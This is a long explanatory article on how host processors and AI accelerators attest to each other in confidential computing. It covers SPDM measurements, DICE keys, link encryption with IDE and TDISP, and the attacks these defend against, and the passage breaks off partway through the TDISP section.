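# Attestation between host processors and AI accelerators, and whether mixed hardware can share one trust boundary

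## What does it mean for a processor and an accelerator to trust each other?

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is working on it. Encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but an ordinary processor needs plain data in memory to compute on, and whoever runs the machine can read that memory. Chip makers have responded with the trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the machine that the hardware closes off from the operator. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines a TEE as an environment that provides "a level of assurance" that outsiders cannot view or change the data in use inside it, or change the code that runs there.

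The best-known TEEs are on the server's main processor, the CPU, but most heavy AI computation runs on an accelerator, a separate chip such as a GPU, TPU or NPU, often from a different maker. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI jobs inside TEEs, describes TEEs as increasingly extending to these chips, with NVIDIA's GPUs and Graphcore's IPUs as examples. For this to work, the data's owner needs good reason to trust both chips and the connection between them.

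Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system and may inform the choice, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 9334 in January 2023. A chip makes no choices, so when engineers say that a processor trusts an accelerator, they mean that somebody has written a rule, such as "hand over the data if these checks succeed", and that the software on the processor follows it.

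### The weights, and who can reach them

A company that wants to run its trained model in someone else's data centre can rent a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that shares a physical server with other customers' machines. The cloud operator controls the hypervisor, the program that creates the VMs and divides memory and processor time among them. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read everything in the VMs, so the company rents a confidential VM, which runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the host's processor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one such technology, explains that the hardware encrypts each VM's memory with a key the hypervisor cannot access, and raises a fault if the hypervisor swaps memory pages or puts old data back.

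The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, reach the confidential VM encrypted. The VM decrypts them, and they must then reach the accelerator. That chip sits on a card connected by PCIe, the standard link between a server's processor and its add-in devices. Such devices commonly use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the server's memory without involving the processor. A confidential VM cannot let an unverified device do this to its private memory.

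A disk or network card can stay outside the trust boundary (the line around every component that may see or change the protected data) because it never needs the plain data. The VM encrypts the data first and leaves the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, a stretch of shared memory outside the TEE, where the device collects it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, points out that an accelerator must hold the weights unencrypted in its own memory to multiply by them, so it has to be inside the boundary.

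The weights are exposed to several parties on their way to the accelerator. The hypervisor is the nearest, since it assigns the accelerator to the VM and sits on the path between them. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao in the Linux kernel's documentation, assumes that a misbehaving host, which need not be malicious, has full control over data in transit between a confidential VM and its devices. The host can read the data, alter it or replay a stale copy. A hypervisor is also a large program with many places to attack, and leaving it outside the trust boundary shrinks the trusted computing base, which is everything whose failure would break the protection.

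The cloud operator controls the hypervisor. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, distinguishes a rogue administrator, who works through software, from an attacker with physical access to the server, who can also read and change the traffic on any connection inside it. Other tenants of the same server can normally reach only their own resources, but a flaw in the isolation may let one of them observe a neighbour, or break out of its VM and gain an administrator's powers.

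An attacker may also target the card. *ACAI* (2023), a design for protecting accelerators on Arm processors, has to account for a device that imitates a genuine one or steals its identity, and for an attacker who silently disconnects the real card and replaces it. Gu and colleagues include subtler tampering in which the genuine card stays in its slot. An attacker who controls the host can write different firmware (the low-level software that runs on a chip's own controllers) to the card, or detach it from its VM and assign it to another.

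An attacker may also tap the link between the processor and the accelerator. *Hermes Attack* (2020) identified unencrypted PCIe traffic as a way to steal neural networks. In the peer-reviewed version, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found that the stolen copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on the 10,000 images of the Cifar10 test set. A company whose main asset is its model could lose exclusive control of it through one unprotected link.

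Confidential computing does not claim to stop every attack on this list. The hypervisor can shut the VM down at any moment, and the *AMD SEV-SNP* primer states that the technology does not guarantee availability. Its coverage of physical attacks is less settled. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes monitoring internal connections and plugging attack devices into a PCIe port among the threats in scope, but excludes long, invasive work such as scraping chips open. Gu and colleagues draw roughly the same line for NVIDIA's GPUs. ANSSI holds that the hardware vendors' own security targets exclude physical attacks. Citing a decade of published attacks on processor TEEs, it advises customers not to rely on confidential computing at all against a provider they consider hostile. Those attacks also matter for any accelerator attached to such a processor.

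### Refusing firmware and reporting it

Both of the main defences against a doctored card depend on digital signatures. The chip's maker signs a piece of data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the data and that nobody has altered it since. The checker learns whose public key it is from a certificate, a signed statement that ties a key to its owner. The key that signed the certificate may need its own certificate, and this certificate chain ends at a top-level key, normally the chip maker's, which the checker has already decided to accept.

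At the other end, inside the chip, the chain of checks stops at the root of trust. This is a hardware component, usually holding a secret key, that everyone assumes works correctly without checking it. Birkholz and colleagues define roots of trust similarly, as the components a manufacturer has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists.

During secure boot, a chip checks the maker's signature on each piece of firmware before running it and refuses anything unsigned. In attestation, the chip records what it is running and signs the record, and a party elsewhere judges it. *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes*, an older textbook account, explains that a machine that only records its start-up could end up in any state, though it can report that state afterwards, while secure boot cancels the start as soon as something differs from what it expected. The Consortium's paper lists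 the two abilities separately, as "authenticated launch" and "attestability", and a TEE may have one without the other.

Secure boot on the card helps the company that owns the weights, but it isn't enough. The check takes place inside a chip that the company cannot see, and a counterfeit card need not perform it. A valid signature shows who released the firmware, but it is little evidence that the firmware is safe to run. An old version with a publicly known vulnerability still carries a valid signature, and only an additional rule against old versions would keep it out. *What measured boot and trusted boot means for Linux* describes the position of a customer on somebody else's machine, who relies on the provider to measure correctly and report honestly, and also to have built something trustworthy in the first place. Attestation under a key that the chip maker certified removes much of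 the first dependence, because the provider cannot forge the signature. The customer still relies on the provider to have built a trustworthy system, and somebody still has to decide which configurations are acceptable.

Attestation alone does not stop a card with bad firmware, which can report the problem accurately and keep running. The protection comes from whoever reads the report and withholds the model weights, which is why ANSSI insists that a secret provider release secrets only after attestation has succeeded. The report is also worthless if an attacker has replaced the measurement code, so attestation needs something like secure boot to protect that code. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 uses secure boot to admit only verified firmware and attestation to give outside systems cryptographic proof of the result.

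### Who judges the evidence

RFC 9334 names the parties in this exchange. The *attester* is the device being checked. It produces *evidence*, which consists mostly of signed measurements. A measurement is either a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of a piece of firmware or the recorded value of a setting. The *verifier* compares the evidence with *reference values*, the measurements it expects to see, which normally come from the chip's maker. It then sends a result to the *relying party*, which bears the risk of trusting the device and acts on the result. The manufacturer is usually also an *endorser*, which vouches that this kind of device measures and signs properly, typically with a certificate.

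The verifier is separate from the relying party for a practical reason: a draft among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* notes that evidence can be complex and that it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to judge it. For example, few companies with a model to protect could say which of a GPU's firmware hashes are good.

RFC 9334 describes a use case similar to the example job. A manufacturer wants to keep a machine-learning model secret from the customers who own the devices it runs on, so its service releases the model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that passes attestation. This pattern occurs twice in the rented server.

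1. The company is the relying party and must decide whether to send the decryption key to the confidential VM. The attester is the host's processor, which signs a report on itself and on the VM's initial contents.
2. The confidential VM is the relying party and must decide whether to pass the decrypted weights to the card. The attester is now the accelerator. The VM may do the verifying itself or send the evidence to an outside service, since one party can hold several roles.

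*PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large models on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU, describes the second step. It treats the interface between the VM and the GPU as untrusted by default, and the VM has to obtain an attestation token from the GPU to confirm that the device is configured as expected. A more cautious company could demand evidence from both chips before releasing any key, but it would then have to judge two reports together.

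The verifier and the relying party each apply their own rules, and the relying party's can be stricter. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that admits to its network only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from a given maker. Similarly, a genuine accelerator with perfect firmware passes the maker's test even in a room where an attacker has the time and tools to tamper with it. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) observes that TEE attestations carry no information about who operates the machine, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes how a malicious operator can therefore serve valid attestations from hardware under their physical control. A company that cares where its weights go needs a policy that requires more than authenticity.

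So far, only the VM has checked the card. On the Linux kernel mailing list, Cameron (2023) asked in *Linux guest kernel threat model for Confidential Computing* why the device should trust the host, and noted that mutual authentication matters in some uses. RFC 9334 allows attestation in both directions. In the example job, it is less important for the card to assess the host than to keep responding only to the VM that checked it. An encrypted link provides much of this protection. In *ACAI*, for example, if an attacker unplugs or reattaches the accelerator during or after attestation, the device can no longer decrypt the traffic.

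### Three things people mean by one trust boundary

A processor and an accelerator can "share one trust boundary" in at least three senses, and a system can satisfy one of them without satisfying another.

In a **single-maker boundary**, one company designs the processor and the accelerator, writes the firmware for both and holds the keys at the top of both certificate chains. Verification is comparatively simple, because one party publishes all the reference values and can change both chips at once, but the customer must trust that company completely. ANSSI lists the manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain, as a potential attacker who could get a copy of the private keys in the hardware or coerce the supplier who has them. The vendors treat such attackers as out of scope. ANSSI also notes that a customer can do without trust in the cloud provider only by assuming that the provider does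 not collude with the manufacturer. If one company both makes the chips and rents them out, that assumption is meaningless. Attestation may still help against an intruder or a rogue employee there, but against the company itself it offers only the company's own signed assurance.

In a **joined boundary**, each chip has its own root of trust, possibly from a different maker. The confidential VM verifies the accelerator, and the two sides agree on keys and encrypt everything that passes between them. On PCIe, SPDM authenticates the device, IDE encrypts the link and TDISP attaches the device to the VM. Lange's Microsoft slide deck, *Confidential Computing Across Devices*, draws the processor's TEE and the device's first as "separate TEEs" and then, with these mechanisms in place, as a "single logical TEE". NVIDIA's confidential GPUs work in this general way. Gu and colleagues stress that these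 GPUs cannot operate without a confidential VM on an Intel or AMD processor.

A joined boundary spares the customer from depending on a single company for everything, but it adds dependencies. The weights are safe only if both makers' hardware and firmware are secure, along with the software inside the VM, and each additional chip inside the boundary is another possible point of failure. Gu and colleagues note that the VM has full privileges to configure the GPU, so an attacker who compromises the VM effectively undermines the GPU's protection too, even if the GPU itself is sound. They cite a series of published flaws in both AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs.

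In a **single-verdict boundary**, one verifier examines the evidence from all the chips and issues one result, an arrangement known as composite attestation. RFC 9334 illustrates it with a router made of many slots. Each slot produces its own evidence, a main slot collects the evidence and sends it to the verifier, and the router is trustworthy only if all its slots are. This suits mixed hardware because evidence is often specific to a device and its vendor, while a verifier can express its results in vendor-neutral terms. The company then needs to trust only one verifier directly and can write its policy once.

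That verifier must itself be trusted, along with its policy and its copy of the reference values. The makers must still be trusted too, because the verifier will approve bad firmware if a maker signs it. Birkholz and colleagues note that attesters vary in strength, as do the results about them, and a simple pass hides these differences. A pass also doesn't encrypt anything. A processor in one rack and a card in another could both pass while the weights cross an unencrypted link to a third device, unless the evidence also ties the two chips to each other and to the connection between them.

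## How does an accelerator prove which firmware it is running?

An accelerator proves which firmware it is running with signed measurements. These must be fresh, or an attacker could submit an old report from when the firmware was still good. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines the messages for this. DMTF, an industry association that writes server management standards, publishes it as DSP0274. No single chip maker owns the format, so a host can use the same messages with a GPU from one company and a network card from another.

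The newest line of the standard is 1.4, which began with version 1.4.0 in May 2025. DMTF still updates older lines because many chips in service use them. Its version list shows corrections to 1.2 and 1.3 in December 2025, and a 1.0.3 edition of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2026) followed in April 2026. The specifications became an international standard in February 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

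In version 1.4.0 of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), a requester sends requests and a responder answers them. In the example job, software on the host is the requester and the accelerator is the responder. The standard requires devices to support only the opening messages, which settle versions and algorithms. Certificates, measurements and encrypted sessions are optional, so a chip whose data sheet lists "SPDM support" may not be able to attest its firmware.

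### Where the signing key comes from

A maker can burn a random secret into a chip's fuses, which are one-time switches, during manufacture. In the simplest arrangement, which DMTF calls the device certificate model, the chip derives a key pair from that secret and the maker signs a certificate for the public key. This device certificate is the last, or leaf, certificate in a chain that starts at the maker's root. The chip signs its reports with the private key. DMTF leaves key generation to the maker but strongly recommends a different key for each device. If a whole product line shared one key, anyone who extracted it from a single card could impersonate all the others.

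A device key of this kind stays the same whatever firmware the chip runs. If the main firmware can use the key, doctored firmware can also use it to sign a false measurement.

The alternative is to derive the signing key from the firmware itself. The best-known design for this is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group. It works in layers, each time the chip resets:

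1. Code in read-only memory hashes the first layer of firmware. It feeds this hash and the fused secret into a one-way function, F, to get a new secret, and then locks the fused secret away until the next reset.
2. The first layer derives the device key pair from its new secret. The maker certified the public half at the factory.
3. The first layer hashes the main firmware, combines the hash with its own secret and derives a second key pair, the alias key.
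4. The first layer signs an alias certificate with the device key, passes the alias private key to the main firmware, and puts its own secrets out of reach before the main firmware starts.

In symbols:

S₁ = F(fused secret, hash of first layer)

S₂ = F(S₁, hash of main firmware)

alias key pair = KeyGen(S₂)

Changing one byte of the main firmware changes its hash, which changes S₂ and therefore the alias key. The modified firmware gets the new private key but cannot recompute the old one, because that would require S₁, which the main firmware never has access to.

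DMTF's alias certificate model allows this scheme but doesn't require it. A device may mix a firmware measurement into its alias keys, and verifiers should treat those keys as liable to change. DMTF describes the device key, which backs the hardware identity, as constant on a given chip regardless of firmware version, so a maker who follows the steps above has to keep the first layer unchanged. A verifier that needs to recognise a particular card should therefore store the device key and expect the alias key to change with each firmware update.

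A new alias key alone does not get the card rejected, because the first layer certifies whatever firmware it finds. Doctored firmware therefore also gets a valid certificate chain to the maker's root. But the first layer can write the hash it measured into the alias certificate, which the main firmware cannot alter without breaking the signature. DMTF allows alias certificates to carry firmware identity and leaves the format to other standards bodies. The worked example below shows how much it matters whether a maker uses this option.

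### The messages in order

The exchange opens with three requests. GET_VERSION returns every SPDM version the device supports, and the host should choose the newest one both sides share. GET_CAPABILITIES returns what the device can do, including whether it can sign measurements. In NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS, the host lists the cryptographic algorithms it supports, and the device picks a set.

Neither side has signed anything yet, so a hypervisor carrying the messages could delete the stronger algorithms from the host's list and leave the two chips with a weak one. This is called a downgrade attack. To catch it, each side keeps an exact copy of all six messages, and the device's later signatures cover its copy. If a message was altered in transit, the two copies differ and the signature check fails. This works only if the attacker cannot forge a signature under the weak algorithm, so a careful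 host does not offer weak algorithms at all.

Next the host fetches the certificates. A device can store up to eight certificate chains in numbered slots. Slot 0 holds the default chain, and a server builder or a customer's IT department may fill others. GET_DIGESTS returns a hash of each chain, so a host with a stored copy can skip the download. GET_CERTIFICATE returns the chain itself, in portions if necessary. The host then checks each signature from the root down to the leaf. This check rejects a counterfeit card that uses a key made by the counterfeiter, because no accepted root leads to that key. It doesn't reject a counterfeit that sends a copy of a genuine card's chain, since certificates are public.

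The host can detect a counterfeit device that presents a copied certificate by sending it a CHALLENGE message. This message contains a 32-byte nonce, a random number that the host uses only once. The device replies with CHALLENGE_AUTH, which contains its own nonce, a hash of its certificate chain and, if the host requested one, a single hash summarising its measurements. The device signs all of this together with the earlier messages, using the private key that belongs to the leaf certificate. A counterfeit doesn't have that key, so it can't produce a valid signature. The signature also lets the host detect tampering with anything the two sides have exchanged since the start of the connection.

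With a GET_MEASUREMENTS request, the host can ask for one measurement block, all of them, or only the number available, and it can choose whether it wants a signature. Signing is slow on a small controller, so DMTF recommends collecting several unsigned replies and requesting one signature at the end that covers them all. If the host sends any other kind of request in between, however, both sides restart their record, and the final signature does not cover the earlier replies. DMTF therefore advises hosts not to use any measurement before they have verified the signature over it.

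The standard defines the format of these blocks but says little about what goes in them. Apart from a few reserved numbers, it does not fix what a given block describes: block 3 might be a boot loader on one maker's card and a configuration table on another's. A device may also report a running hash, which starts at zero and folds in one item after another:

new value = hash(old value followed by next item)

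Here the order of loading affects the result, so a verifier needs to know the maker's exact sequence. A host can read an unfamiliar accelerator's blocks with a standard parser, but it needs the maker's documentation to interpret them.

The last step is to open an encrypted session. In KEY_EXCHANGE and its reply, each side sends a public key made for this session only. Each side then combines its own private key with the other's public key to compute the same secret, a method called Diffie-Hellman. The device signs a transcript that includes both public keys, so an attacker in the middle cannot substitute their own. FINISH and its reply carry checksums that the two sides can compute only if they derived the same secret, which confirms the keys and protects the whole handshake. Because KEY_EXCHANGE already authenticates the device, a host that opens a session can skip CHALLENGE.

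The session also defends against an attack that nonces cannot stop, in which a fake card in the slot forwards each fresh challenge to a genuine card elsewhere and sends back a fresh, valid signature. The genuine card derives the session keys, so the fake can only pass along ciphertext. If the host requests the measurements inside the session, they come from the chip that holds those keys.

Two chips can also start a session from a pre-shared key, a secret that both already hold. This suits small devices that cannot handle certificates. DMTF warns that such a session has no connection to the signatures in earlier messages, so an attacker might pair a genuine card's signed report with a session to something other than that card. A host that has already received a signed reply should not use this option unless some other mechanism ties the reply to the session.

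### One report in numbers

Suppose the host and the accelerator have agreed to use SHA-384, a hash function with a 48-byte output, and ECDSA P-384, a common elliptic-curve signature scheme with 96-byte signatures. The host sends a GET_MEASUREMENTS request for all measurement blocks and a signature. The 45-byte request consists of a 4-byte header, the host's 32-byte nonce (beginning a35f, say), one byte for the certificate slot, and 8 bytes of optional context.

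The device in this invented example reports three blocks:

| Block | What it describes | Value | Size of value | Size of block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mutable firmware | hash beginning 9f2c | 48 bytes | 55 bytes |
| 2 | Security version number | 7 | 8 bytes | 15 bytes |
| 254 | Device mode | normal operation, no debugging | 16 bytes | 23 bytes |

Each block adds 7 bytes of labels to its value, and the three blocks total 93 bytes. The device puts an 8-byte header before the blocks and adds its own 32-byte nonce, a 2-byte length field and a copy of the host's context after them. The reply is 143 bytes long without the signature and 239 bytes with it.

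The device now builds the transcript from the six opening messages (V), the host's 45-byte request (Q) and the first 143 bytes of its own reply (R).

h = SHA-384(V followed by Q followed by R)

The accelerator signs h, the hash of the message transcript, together with a fixed label, "measurements signing", so that no one can pass the signature off as the answer to a different kind of message. The host computes h itself from the messages it sent and received, then checks the signature against the public key in the leaf certificate.

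If the check succeeds, the verifier compares the values with its own rules and the maker's reference values. For example, a verifier that requires a published firmware hash, a security version of at least 6, normal operation and no debugging since the last reset would accept the card.

Debug access can let someone read or change a chip's secrets, and DMTF advises against trusting a device while its most intrusive debug mode is active. The device-mode block has one field for the modes the device can report and another for their current state. A zero in the second field shows that a mode is inactive only if the first field shows that the device can report that mode. A verifier that reads only the second field may therefore approve a chip with its debug port open.

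Suppose an attacker changes one byte of the firmware and gets around secure boot, which should refuse to load the altered version. The new hash, which begins 41b7, will differ from the old one in about half of its 384 bits. If the device reports the new hash correctly, the signature will be valid, but the hash won't match the expected one.

The doctored firmware might report 9f2c instead. On a chip with DICE-style alias keys, the signature check fails if the firmware presents the old alias certificate, because it does not have the old private key. If it presents the new certificate, the signature and block 1 both pass. The verifier can then detect the false report only if the certificate contains 41b7, the hash that the first layer measured, and the verifier checks it. On a chip whose firmware can use a fixed device key directly, the false report succeeds.

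An attacker could also save yesterday's 239-byte reply, from when the card still ran good firmware, and replay it in answer to today's request. Yesterday's signature covers a request with yesterday's nonce. The host's transcript contains today's request, with the nonce beginning a35f, so its hash is different and the signature check fails. The attacker can't fix this by editing the reply, because the host takes the nonce from its own copy of the request. A random 32-byte nonce has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so there is no realistic chance that it will repeat. If the host had asked for an unsigned report outside a session, the request would have carried no nonce and the replay would have worked.

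The device includes its own nonce so that its answers differ even when the requests are identical. This prevents the host from choosing all the text that the device signs.

A fresh signature can cover an old measurement, because some devices measure their firmware only at start-up and report the stored values from then on. The capabilities message shows whether a device can take new measurements without a reset. If it cannot and the host needs a new measurement, DMTF requires the device to be reset first.

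### Who checks whom

In the usual exchange, the host side sends requests and the accelerator responds. SPDM also allows mutual authentication, in which the device checks the host. DMTF has deprecated the original method, based on CHALLENGE, and recommends one built into session setup. The device requests mutual authentication by setting a flag in its reply to KEY_EXCHANGE. Because the device is the responder and cannot normally send requests, it wraps its requests for the host's certificates inside replies. The host then signs the transcript in its FINISH message, which proves that it holds the private key for the certificate the device selected.

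This would let an accelerator accept sessions only from hosts with a particular owner's certificates. The accelerator could not learn what software the host is running this way, because in this phase it can request only certificates and their hashes. DMTF permits two chips to run a second connection with the roles reversed, which an accelerator could use to request the host's measurements if the host supports this.

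Accelerators seem to make little use of any of this, probably for practical reasons. A newly started confidential VM has no fused secret or maker's certificate, so something else would have to give it an identity. The accelerator would need a list of accepted roots, plus reference values if it also had to check the host's software, and somebody would have to keep both current in the card's firmware. The card also has little of its own to protect in the example job, though that changes if it holds secrets before the host connects or if several customers share it.

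DMTF published version 1.0.0 of its authorization specification in December 2025 (*All Published Versions of DSP0289*). The specification lets a device verify that a requester has the right to use a protected function, according to DMTF's announcement, *Now Available*. An accelerator could use this check, for instance, to restrict firmware updates without having to assess the host's own firmware.

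### How the messages travel

SPDM messages can cross any connection that delivers them in full. The PCIe specification defines how to use them over PCIe in a standard called Component Measurement and Authentication (CMA). The messages go through Data Object Exchange (DOE), a mailbox among the card's configuration registers. Software writes the request into the mailbox 32 bits at a time and reads the reply back the same way. This is slow, but it needs no device driver or direct memory access, so the host can query a card before giving it any access to memory. A hypervisor on the path can block the messages but cannot forge the replies.

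The other common route is the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP), also from DMTF. It connects a server's management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard, to the server's cards over PCIe or I2C, a simple two-wire bus. The controller can check a card's firmware independently of the main processor. However, the server's operator usually controls it, so its result does not help a customer who distrusts the operator. DMTF's *libspdm*, a free reference implementation, supports both routes, as well as storage devices, ordinary network connections and CXL. NVIDIA's open-source Linux driver can include it.

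Linux has been slower to adopt SPDM. *spdm: Introduce library to authenticate devices* (Cameron and Wunner, 2024) proposed a kernel library that would work over any transport. In February 2026, developers were still discussing a patch that would give ordinary programs the certificate chain and the transcript (Wunner, 2026, *rspdm: Multicast received signatures via netlink*). A program with the transcript can check the signature itself, or send everything to an outside verifier, without relying on the kernel's check.

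SPDM 1.4 adds algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could work out a private key from the public key in a certificate, and its owner could then sign reports for any firmware. It could also decrypt sessions recorded years earlier. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) lists ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for establishing a shared secret. With ML-KEM, the host sends a temporary public key, which the device uses to encrypt the material from which both sides derive the secret. PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management*, from a company that sells such cryptography, describes 1.4 as the first version to cover both authentication and key exchange with quantum-resistant algorithms. DMTF (2025) and partners including the PCIe and CXL standards groups presented the change as alignment with CNSA 2.0, the US National Security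 Agency's list of approved algorithms for national security systems.

At the strength that CNSA 2.0 calls for, an ML-DSA signature takes 4,627 bytes, so the 239-byte reply in the example would grow to 4,770 bytes. Certificates grow too, since each contains a public key and a signature. Version 1.4 has wider length fields for certificate chains above 64 kilobytes. In workshop slides from before its release, DMTF warned hardware designers that I2C is insufficient for the new algorithms and advised them to build the algorithms into silicon. The reference library supports all three algorithms, but only with one of its two bundled cryptography packages. Chips already in service are harder to upgrade, because a maker may have no safe way to replace an identity key or the read-only code that uses it.

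### What a valid signature leaves open

A report that passes every check, like the maker's signature on the firmware itself, is no evidence that the release is free of flaws. Suppose that release 7 in the example has a bug in the code that handles incoming commands. The hash still begins 9f2c and every check succeeds, because the reference value describes the flawed release. An attacker who then exploits the bug can take over the running firmware without touching the stored image, and a measurement from start-up will not change. (Theft of the signing keys themselves would defeat the checks in another way.)

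Under SPDM, if a device updates its code or configuration during an open session and the update changes its measurements, the device must by default end the session, so the host has to attest it again. The host can waive this rule when it opens the session and let the device decide whether to end it. The rule would not make the device end the session if an attacker took over its running firmware, because the attacker does not go through the update process.

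The security version number lets a verifier reject old firmware versions. When the maker fixes the flaw, it releases new firmware with a higher number, and verifiers can raise their minimum from 6 to 8 to reject release 7. Until the maker finds the flaw and each verifier raises its minimum, an accelerator running the flawed release passes every check in the example.

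## How does a verified accelerator gain access to protected memory?

Once the accelerator passes every check, the confidential VM has verified that a genuine chip with acceptable firmware answered. The VM should not send the weights yet, because the hypervisor controls the paths between the host processor and the accelerator.

Data moves between the server and the accelerator along two paths. In direct memory access (DMA), the accelerator reads and writes the server's memory. In memory-mapped I/O (MMIO), the processor uses ordinary memory addresses to read and write the accelerator's control registers and some of its memory. Both paths rely on page tables, which translate the addresses that a VM or device uses into physical locations. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor fills in these tables for its VMs and for the IOMMU, the unit in the processor that translates the addresses devices use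 for DMA.

### What the hypervisor can still change

Intel's (2023) specification for TDX Connect, its technology for attaching devices to confidential VMs, lists the attacks that remain. In a remapping attack, the VM writes the weights to an address meant for the accelerator's memory, but the hypervisor has pointed that address at another device or at ordinary memory. A subtler version swaps two of the accelerator's own pages, so that a value meant for one register lands in another. The hypervisor can also reprogram the PCIe switches, the chips that connect several cards to one port on the processor, to misroute or drop packets.

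The card's settings are another weak point. Before the VM gets access to the accelerator, the hypervisor can set the card's registers to values that help an attacker. This does not change the firmware, so the firmware's hash is still correct.

Every PCIe packet carries a requester ID that identifies its sender, and the IOMMU uses this ID to choose a page table. A malicious card could put the accelerator's ID on its own packets and read any memory the accelerator may read. The hypervisor could also map the accelerator's registers into an accomplice's VM and leave that mapping in place when it assigns the accelerator to the victim.

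The measurements from the previous section reveal none of this, because they describe the card and not the hypervisor's page tables. The VM can either keep the accelerator out of its private memory and encrypt everything it sends, or let the accelerator in under rules that the hypervisor cannot override.

### Counting copies and encryptions

A bounce buffer lets the accelerator use a VM's data without access to the VM's protected memory. *Software Enabling for Intel TDX in Support of TEE-I/O*, a white paper from Intel (2022), describes how the VM's software encrypts the data as it copies it to shared memory. The accelerator then fetches the data and decrypts it with a key that it shares with the VM.

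With direct access, the accelerator reads the VM's private memory itself. The data must still be encrypted on the link, because an attacker may be tapping it, but the PCIe ports at each end do this in hardware.

| | Bounce buffer | Direct access |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 2 (private memory to shared memory, shared memory to accelerator) | 1 (private memory to accelerator) |
| Encryptions | 1, by software on the processor | 1, by the processor's PCIe port |
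| Decryptions | 1, by the accelerator | 1, by the accelerator's PCIe port |
| Memory traffic for 10 GB of weights | 30 GB | 10 GB |

The last row counts reads and writes of the server's memory. With a bounce buffer, the processor reads 10 GB and writes 10 GB of ciphertext, and the accelerator reads that ciphertext. The table omits the memory controller's encryption of private memory because both routes include it. Encrypting the link as well as using a bounce buffer adds a second encryption and a second decryption.

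So in the simple case, direct access doesn't reduce the amount of cryptography, but it removes one copy and frees processor cores from encrypting. It also replaces some custom software. As Intel noted in 2023, a VM that uses a bounce buffer has to set up a secure session with the device's own software, typically through a proprietary protocol. Each accelerator maker has to design such a protocol, and each customer has to trust it.

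The bounce buffer has a security advantage because the accelerator can read only what the VM puts there. With direct access, the accelerator can reach much more. In Intel's 2023 design, the IOMMU translates the accelerator's requests through the VM's own page tables, and the VM has no finer way to limit them. An attacker who takes over the accelerator's running firmware, as in the release 7 example, can then read other secrets in the VM's private memory, including data the accelerator never needed.

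### Encrypting the link

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) is the PCIe feature that protects the direct route. PCIe moves data in packets. Each has a header, which gives the type of request, the address and the sender, and most also carry data, the payload. An IDE port processes every protected packet with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that encrypts and authenticates in one operation:

(ciphertext, tag) = AES-GCM(key, counter, header, payload)

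The port encrypts the payload but leaves the header readable, because switches need it to route the packet. The authentication tag covers both, so if anyone changes a bit of either, the receiver computes a different tag and rejects the packet. The counter advances with each packet, so a replayed packet fails the same check, as does the next packet to arrive after one has been deleted. Someone tapping the link can still see which addresses the two chips use, and when.

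The 96-bit (12-byte) tag adds just under 5 percent to a write with a 256-byte payload if every packet carries its own tag.

IDE can protect a connection with link streams or selective streams. A link stream runs between two neighbouring ports, so any switch between the processor and the accelerator has to decrypt and re-encrypt each packet. The switch therefore has access to the unencrypted weights and must be inside the trust boundary. A selective stream runs from the processor's port to the accelerator's, and switches along the way forward ciphertext that they cannot decrypt. TDX Connect requires selective streams for the devices it admits to private memory. A hypervisor that reprograms a switch can then still cause denial of service by dropping or delaying packets, but it cannot read the data.

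The accelerator's port receives its keys over the SPDM session, in messages defined by the IDE key management protocol (IDE_KM). On an Intel processor, the TDX module, a small piece of trusted firmware that manages confidential VMs, generates a key and installs it in the processor's port. It sends the accelerator a copy in a KEY_PROG message, which the accelerator acknowledges. A K_SET_GO message then makes the accelerator start using the key. The two sides repeat this for writes, read requests and replies in each direction, so one stream needs six keys. Each kind of traffic has its own keys because PCIe allows one kind to overtake another, which would put a single shared counter out of sync.

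The hypervisor carries the IDE keys to the card's mailbox in messages that SPDM has already encrypted. This connects the link to the identity check, because only the chip that signed the SPDM handshake can read the keys and decrypt the weights.

Encryption alone does not identify which software on the host sent a packet. The processor's port chooses the stream by address, so a write from the hypervisor to the accelerator's registers uses the same stream and key as a write from the VM. IDE therefore marks each packet with a T bit, for "trusted". The processor's hardware sets the bit to 1 only if the access went through a confidential VM's private page tables, and the accelerator rejects any packet addressed to the VM's registers with a T bit of 0.

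The T bit also applies to packets sent to the processor. When a packet arrives with the bit set, the processor's port checks that it came over a selective stream and that its requester ID is registered for that stream. A malicious card that uses the accelerator's ID fails because it doesn't have the keys. The IOMMU then looks up the address in a separate set of page tables, which only the TDX module can change. These tables lead to the same translations that the processor uses for the VM, so the accelerator and the VM access the same memory at the same address.

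### Locking, inspecting and starting the interface

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a chapter of the PCIe 7.0 specification, guards against a card that the hypervisor configured badly before the VM received it, which IDE does not do. TDISP works on device interfaces. An interface may be a whole accelerator or a virtual function, a slice of the card that looks like a separate device to software. Only one VM can hold an interface at a time.

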